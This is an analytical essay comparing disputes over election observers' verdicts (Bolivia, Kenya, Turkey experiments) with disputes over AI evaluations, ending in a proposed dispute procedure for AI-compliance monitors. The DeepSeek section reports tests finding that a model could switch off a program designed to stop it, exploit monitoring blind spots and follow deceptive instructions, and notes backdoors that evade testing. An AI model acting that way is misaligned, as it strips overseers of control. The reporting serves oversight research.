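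When Idrobo and colleagues fitted sloping lines instead of flat averages, the jump disappeared. In a formal test, they estimated it at 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3. The data gave no good evidence of a jump but couldn't rule out a moderate one.

The OAS had also reported a late surge in the slower official count, but this came from a coding error. The analyst's software had sorted the times alphabetically, so 7:01 p.m. came straight after 7:01 a.m. Sorting them chronologically removed the surge. Another researcher, David Rosnick, spotted the error once the data and code were public.

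It probably wasn't the first error of this kind. After Honduras's disputed election in 2017, an OAS report said the opposition's lead had collapsed in the same way in every department. Idrobo and colleagues found that the charts for all 18 departments had an identical shape, apparently because the analyst had plotted the national trend each time.

### The case for irregularities

Irfan Nooruddin, the political scientist who analysed the Bolivian count for the OAS, had set out his case in Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* (2020). In the last 5% of the count, Morales gained about 167,000 votes and Mesa 50,000. Nooruddin accepted that the polling tables counted late might be in Morales strongholds, but thought that so sharp a change at an arbitrary point still needed explaining.

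Nooruddin answered his critics in August 2020 in *Comment on the 2019 Bolivia Presidential Election and OAS Statistical Analysis*. He said that his results held under their preferred method and that he had never alleged fraud. The critics had accused him of leaving out about 4% of the tables. He replied that he had reported those tables separately because they had no time stamps in the preliminary count. He also pointed out that his chapter came after 86 pages of other findings by OAS specialists.

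Idrobo and colleagues examined the statistics, and they say their work doesn't show the election was free of fraud. The head of the Organization of American States (OAS) spoke of fraud and called the audit "irrefutable", so most of the people acting on Nooruddin's work never heard about his caution.

In 2024, economists Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover made a different argument for fraud. They compared the order in which tables reported in 2019 with the order in the 2016 referendum, and attributed 2.88 points of Morales's lead to fraud. Without those points, his final lead of 10.57 points would have been too small to avoid a runoff. Idrobo and colleagues reply that two different votes need not follow the same trend, and that the 2016 and 2019 figures were already converging before the pause. They also couldn't reproduce the result, because Escobari and Hoover shared their source data but declined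 to share their code or final dataset.

The OAS could have avoided much of the damage by saying in its first statement only that the pause needed an explanation. In August 2020, eight months after the final report and nine months after Morales had left, its analyst announced that his data and code were public. Idrobo and colleagues recommend that observers decide in advance when they will use statistical evidence, have someone review it, and publish the data and code with the report.

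Research has found the OAS less willing than non-governmental observers to question elections, so nobody could easily have dismissed it as a habitual critic. Its criticism therefore deserved extra weight, by the reasoning applied earlier to Zimbabwe. But a reputation for leniency protects only against bias, and the OAS's analysis failed because of mistakes.

### Kenya's annulled election

In Kenya in 2017, the observers erred in the other direction. After the 8 August vote, the electoral commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by about 54% to 45%. Before the declaration, missions from the European Union, the African Union and the Carter Center had largely praised the voting and counting, although they noted that the process wasn't over. A Kenyan observer group's parallel vote tabulation also came close to the official result.

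On 1 September the Supreme Court annulled the election by four votes to two. Kenya became the first African country whose courts had overturned a presidential election, according to *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, 2026). The majority objected mainly to how the commission had sent and checked the results. It had declared a winner before it had all the forms from polling stations. It had also refused to give the court full access to its computer servers, and the judges held that against it. They did not find that Odinga had won. He boycotted the repeat election in October, and Kenyatta took 98% of the vote.

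The observers may have described the polling stations accurately, but the court objected to what happened afterwards. The observers issued their statements two days after the vote, which made it hard to cover those later events, and many people read their praise as approval of the whole election. In the two-developer example, a monitor could likewise read A's logs correctly and miss a fault in the system that delivered them.

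Unlike observers, the Kenyan court could also order the commission to open its records and draw conclusions when the commission didn't comply. A and B could give their arbitrator the same powers by contract.

### What conflicting verdicts do

Morrison and colleagues measured how conflicting verdicts from international observers affect unrest after elections. They studied 328 observed elections between 1990 and 2012 in 115 countries that were not liberal democracies, and counted protests, violence and other confrontations over the following month. With all other variables at their averages, their model predicts about 12 such events when two observer missions both condemn an election, and fewer than two when one condemns it and the other approves.

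Governments choose which observers to invite, so the elections with conflicting verdicts may have differed from the rest in other ways. Morrison and colleagues adjusted for election quality, earlier unrest and several other factors, and the pattern remained. They also ran an experiment, which removes most of this problem.

In a December 2022 experiment, 583 people in Turkey, recruited through Facebook advertisements, read about an imaginary future election that one side had won by a single percentage point. Some read that both the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Organization of Turkic States had condemned the election. Others read that one had condemned it and the other had approved, with the roles assigned at random. People who read the conflicting verdicts were more likely to call the election free and fair and less likely to support protests. Their support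 for threats and vandalism also appeared lower, but those effects were too uncertain to count as findings. Only 14% of the participants supported the governing party, whose leader had won about 53% of the vote in 2018, so the results mostly describe the opposition.

After an election, less unrest can save lives, but it can also let a rigged result stand. For companies A and B, the danger is that A responds to a correct verdict of "violation" by commissioning another monitor that says "compliant". B might recognise the trick, but customers and regulators might conclude that the experts disagree. The companies should therefore name the second monitor before any dispute begins and ignore opinions from anyone else.

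### Who changes their mind

Voters don't seem to respond to clean reports as B does in the earlier calculations, where a clean report lowers its doubt. The political scientists Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather surveyed people before and after elections in the United States, Tunisia and Georgia for their 2022 book, *Monitors and Meddlers*. They found that the presence of observers had little effect on trust. Positive reports didn't raise it, and negative reports lowered it somewhat. Weeks, Daxecker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Roundtable Review 16-30*, a set of reviews of the book, that mainly the losing side's supporters changed their minds, mostly towards less trust, while the winners' supporters were set in their views.

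One of the reviewers, Inken von Borzyskowski, notes that Bush and Prather could randomly assign what people read but not which party they supported, so something else about the losing side's supporters might explain why they reacted differently.

A company deciding whether to delay an expensive training job has stronger reasons than a voter to weigh a report carefully. But B's staff may still react like a losing party's supporters, because they already suspect A and will remember an accusation better than a year of clean reports. If so, a false alarm would reduce their trust in A more than a correct report would raise it, and a quiet retraction months later wouldn't restore that trust.

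### Attacks on the observer

Governments also respond to criticism by attacking whoever made it. After Russia's 2007 election, the Kremlin called the observers' findings "biased, groundless and unbalanced". In 2021 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, called a European Union mission a delegation of spies. Opposition parties do this too, as some of Kenya's opposition leaders did in 2017.

Özkaraca and Pratt tested two kinds of rebuttal in experiments about a hypothetical disputed election in Kenya. In one, the government said the observers misunderstood the country and relied on biased sources. In the other, it cited approval from the East African Community, which researchers class as a low-quality monitor.

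About 1,000 Kenyans took part in the first experiment. Reading a critical report lowered their rating of the election by about two points on a scale from 0 to 10, from a starting average of 5.1. Neither rebuttal changed the average much. Strong supporters of the imaginary president became more confident in the election and opponents became less so, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In the second experiment, 205 current and former US foreign policy officials took part in a simulated meeting of the National Security Council. The critical report lowered their confidence in the election by about 25 points out of 100. Attacking the observers restored about eight of those points, and citing the friendly monitor had a similar effect. The evidence for both effects is weak (p = 0.06 and 0.09), and only about 2% of the officials contacted replied. Of the two responses, only attacking the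 observers made the officials less willing to keep sending aid.

The Kenyans resisted the kind of second opinion that had swayed people in the Turkish experiment, possibly because the Kenyan government itself produced the friendly verdict as a rebuttal, whereas the Turkish participants read about two missions that disagreed. A second opinion may be more persuasive when the accused party doesn't appear to have arranged it. For A and B, a distant official, such as a foreign regulator, may be easier to confuse than people who know both companies well.

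### The DeepSeek tests

Disputes over AI evaluations have been less violent, but the parties have behaved in some of the same ways. The US government found in its September 2025 tests that DeepSeek's safeguards were easy to get around. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had published its own safety tests in the journal *Nature*. The company rated its R1 model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of an older version of GPT-4o, and said its risk-control system made the model considerably safer.

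Both sets of results can be right. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without the company's filters, so Americans have good reason to test them that way. A customer of DeepSeek's own service has more reason to care about the filtered version. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, criticised the government's report on other grounds. He argued that it had found no backdoor or spyware and had presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national threat.

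The argument continued in 2026. A Chinese AI safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model in October and found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). It also found that the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit blind spots in monitoring and obey deceptive instructions during long tasks. A sceptical reader in Beijing should take these findings more seriously than a report from Washington, because a Chinese group has less reason than an American one to exaggerate DeepSeek's faults.

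Politicians and state media have argued more about motives. On 19 October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Global Times' *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek's taillights* (2026) called the ban absurd and a sign of American anxiety. In November a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and argued that much of their apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. It also warned that Chinese models could behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations might not detect.

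That warning may be justified, since testing can't detect some backdoors. But it also means DeepSeek could never clear itself by passing a test. DeepSeek also can't answer the congressional report's classified annex. To be fair, an accuser should state what evidence would show the accusation is wrong.

Some Americans want official verdicts much sooner. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the proposal, introduces it as a product of confrontational thinking and tells readers to approach it critically. Automated tests can produce a lot of data in 72 hours, but outsiders would have little time to find a sorting error like the one in Bolivia. The department could label early results as provisional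 and publish the test code with them, leaving out any dangerous requests.

### METR and Anthropic's risk report

METR's dispute with Anthropic was friendlier and largely about wording. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which also calculated a figure just under two, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

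Anthropic had reasons for its wording. Its best estimate was below two, and the private report said the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR also accepted the company's main conclusion that the risk was low. But a reader of the public version couldn't tell that the company thought it might already have passed two.

METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR's own figures were also uncertain. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks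 than its competitors'. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

The two sides' headline numbers also measured different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's "about twice as fast" compares the company's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. If both of METR's estimates are right, the company would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This calculation ignores any help from AI in the earlier period, but it shows that both headline numbers could be true.

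METR has handled some other disagreements with Anthropic in ways that A and B could copy. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, from February, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence didn't show this. After Anthropic planned changes, METR published both its original review and an updated one, explained the differences and told readers to rely on the original.

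A lighter review in October covered the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developer's wishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes. That disclosure helps readers, but B shouldn't accept an agreement that gives A such a veto, because B would never see a review that A had blocked.

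### A procedure for disputes

A and B could write the following steps into their deal:

1. **Notice.** The monitor sends both companies a provisional verdict at the same moment, with a reason from the agreed list. A receives the full reasoning and has five days to correct facts or add evidence. It can't block or reword the verdict.
2. **Sealed evidence.** Within an hour of the notice, the monitor's operator publishes commitments to the exact logs, model, prompt, code and reasoning behind the verdict. It gives the files to a second reader, whom both companies approved when they signed the deal. If A refuses to provide a record that the deal requires, the verdict stands.
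3. **Re-run.** A monitor from a different developer, also named in advance, reads the same evidence without seeing the first verdict or its reasoning. It then reads A's reply and reports whether this changes its answer.
4. **Human ruling.** Three people examine the disputed point and vote. Each company appoints one, and a lottery picks the third from a list that both accept. They can order a re-computation of part of A's work, and they have to give reasons.
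5. **Published correction.** The operator publishes the original verdict, the ruling and the cause of any mistake on the register that both companies use. It leaves the original in place and marks it as overturned.

The second reader checks the analysis, as the public did once the Bolivian data were available. A can't publish its logs, but someone other than the monitor's operator still has to be able to look for an error like the alphabetical sort. The second reader therefore needs the code and the raw times as well as the verdict.

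The deal also needs a deadline for resolving disputes, because a cheating company would want to prolong them. The companies could agree to keep the deal in force for 21 days after a notice. If A has caused a delay and the panel hasn't ruled by then, B is free to act as if A had broken the deal. B should be able to challenge a "compliant" verdict in the same way, but perhaps only twice a year, so that it can't burden A with constant complaints.

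### A false alarm

Suppose A runs two training jobs in March, each using 600,000 chip-hours. Both start from the same open model, but neither builds on the other. Each is below the limit of a million chip-hours, so neither needs a safety test. Because the jobs share a starting point, the monitor mistakenly treats them as one and reports "violation", with the reason "no test on record".

B's doubt about A rises from 30% to about 89%. Without a procedure, B would probably start its own untested job that day. The deal requires B to wait, and the operator seals the evidence. A replies that the rule refers to a second job that starts from weights the first had saved, and that this one didn't.

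On day six the second monitor reads the files and returns "compliant". If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, B's doubt falls only to about 45%. The second monitor is still nearly as likely to have missed a violation as the first is to have raised a false alarm, so the case goes to the panel.

The panel asks for the saved state from early in the second job. A machine that both companies trust starts from the open model, repeats the first stretch of training and gets the same state. If A had secretly continued from the first job, the states wouldn't have matched. On day 15 the panel rules that the jobs were separate.

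| Stage | B's doubt about A |
|---|---|
| Before the report | 30% |
| First monitor reports "violation" | 89% |
| Second monitor reports "compliant" | 45% |
| Panel rules for A | 4% |

The last figure assumes that the panel is right 95% of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to the monitors'. B ends up about as confident in A as it would have been after an ordinary clean report, but the dispute made it wait 15 days.

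In the correction, the operator explains that the monitor mistook a shared starting point for a continuation. A and B then add a column to the job list for the fingerprint of each job's starting weights, so an ordinary program can check this in future. The operator also adds the case to the monitor's trial set and recalculates its false alarm rate.

The companies would have to decide whether to keep the provisional verdict confidential until the panel rules. If it leaks on the first day, A's customers may hear the accusation and miss the correction two weeks later. But keeping it confidential gives A time to prepare a campaign against the monitor. One compromise is to publish the notice's fingerprint immediately and its contents on the day of the ruling or the deadline, whichever comes first. Neither company could then hide the dispute or later change what the notice said.

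Two states could follow the same steps up to the ruling, but no court could make the loser comply. A state that refused to open its records would face only the consequences the other state had threatened in advance, such as ending the agreement or resuming its own training runs.
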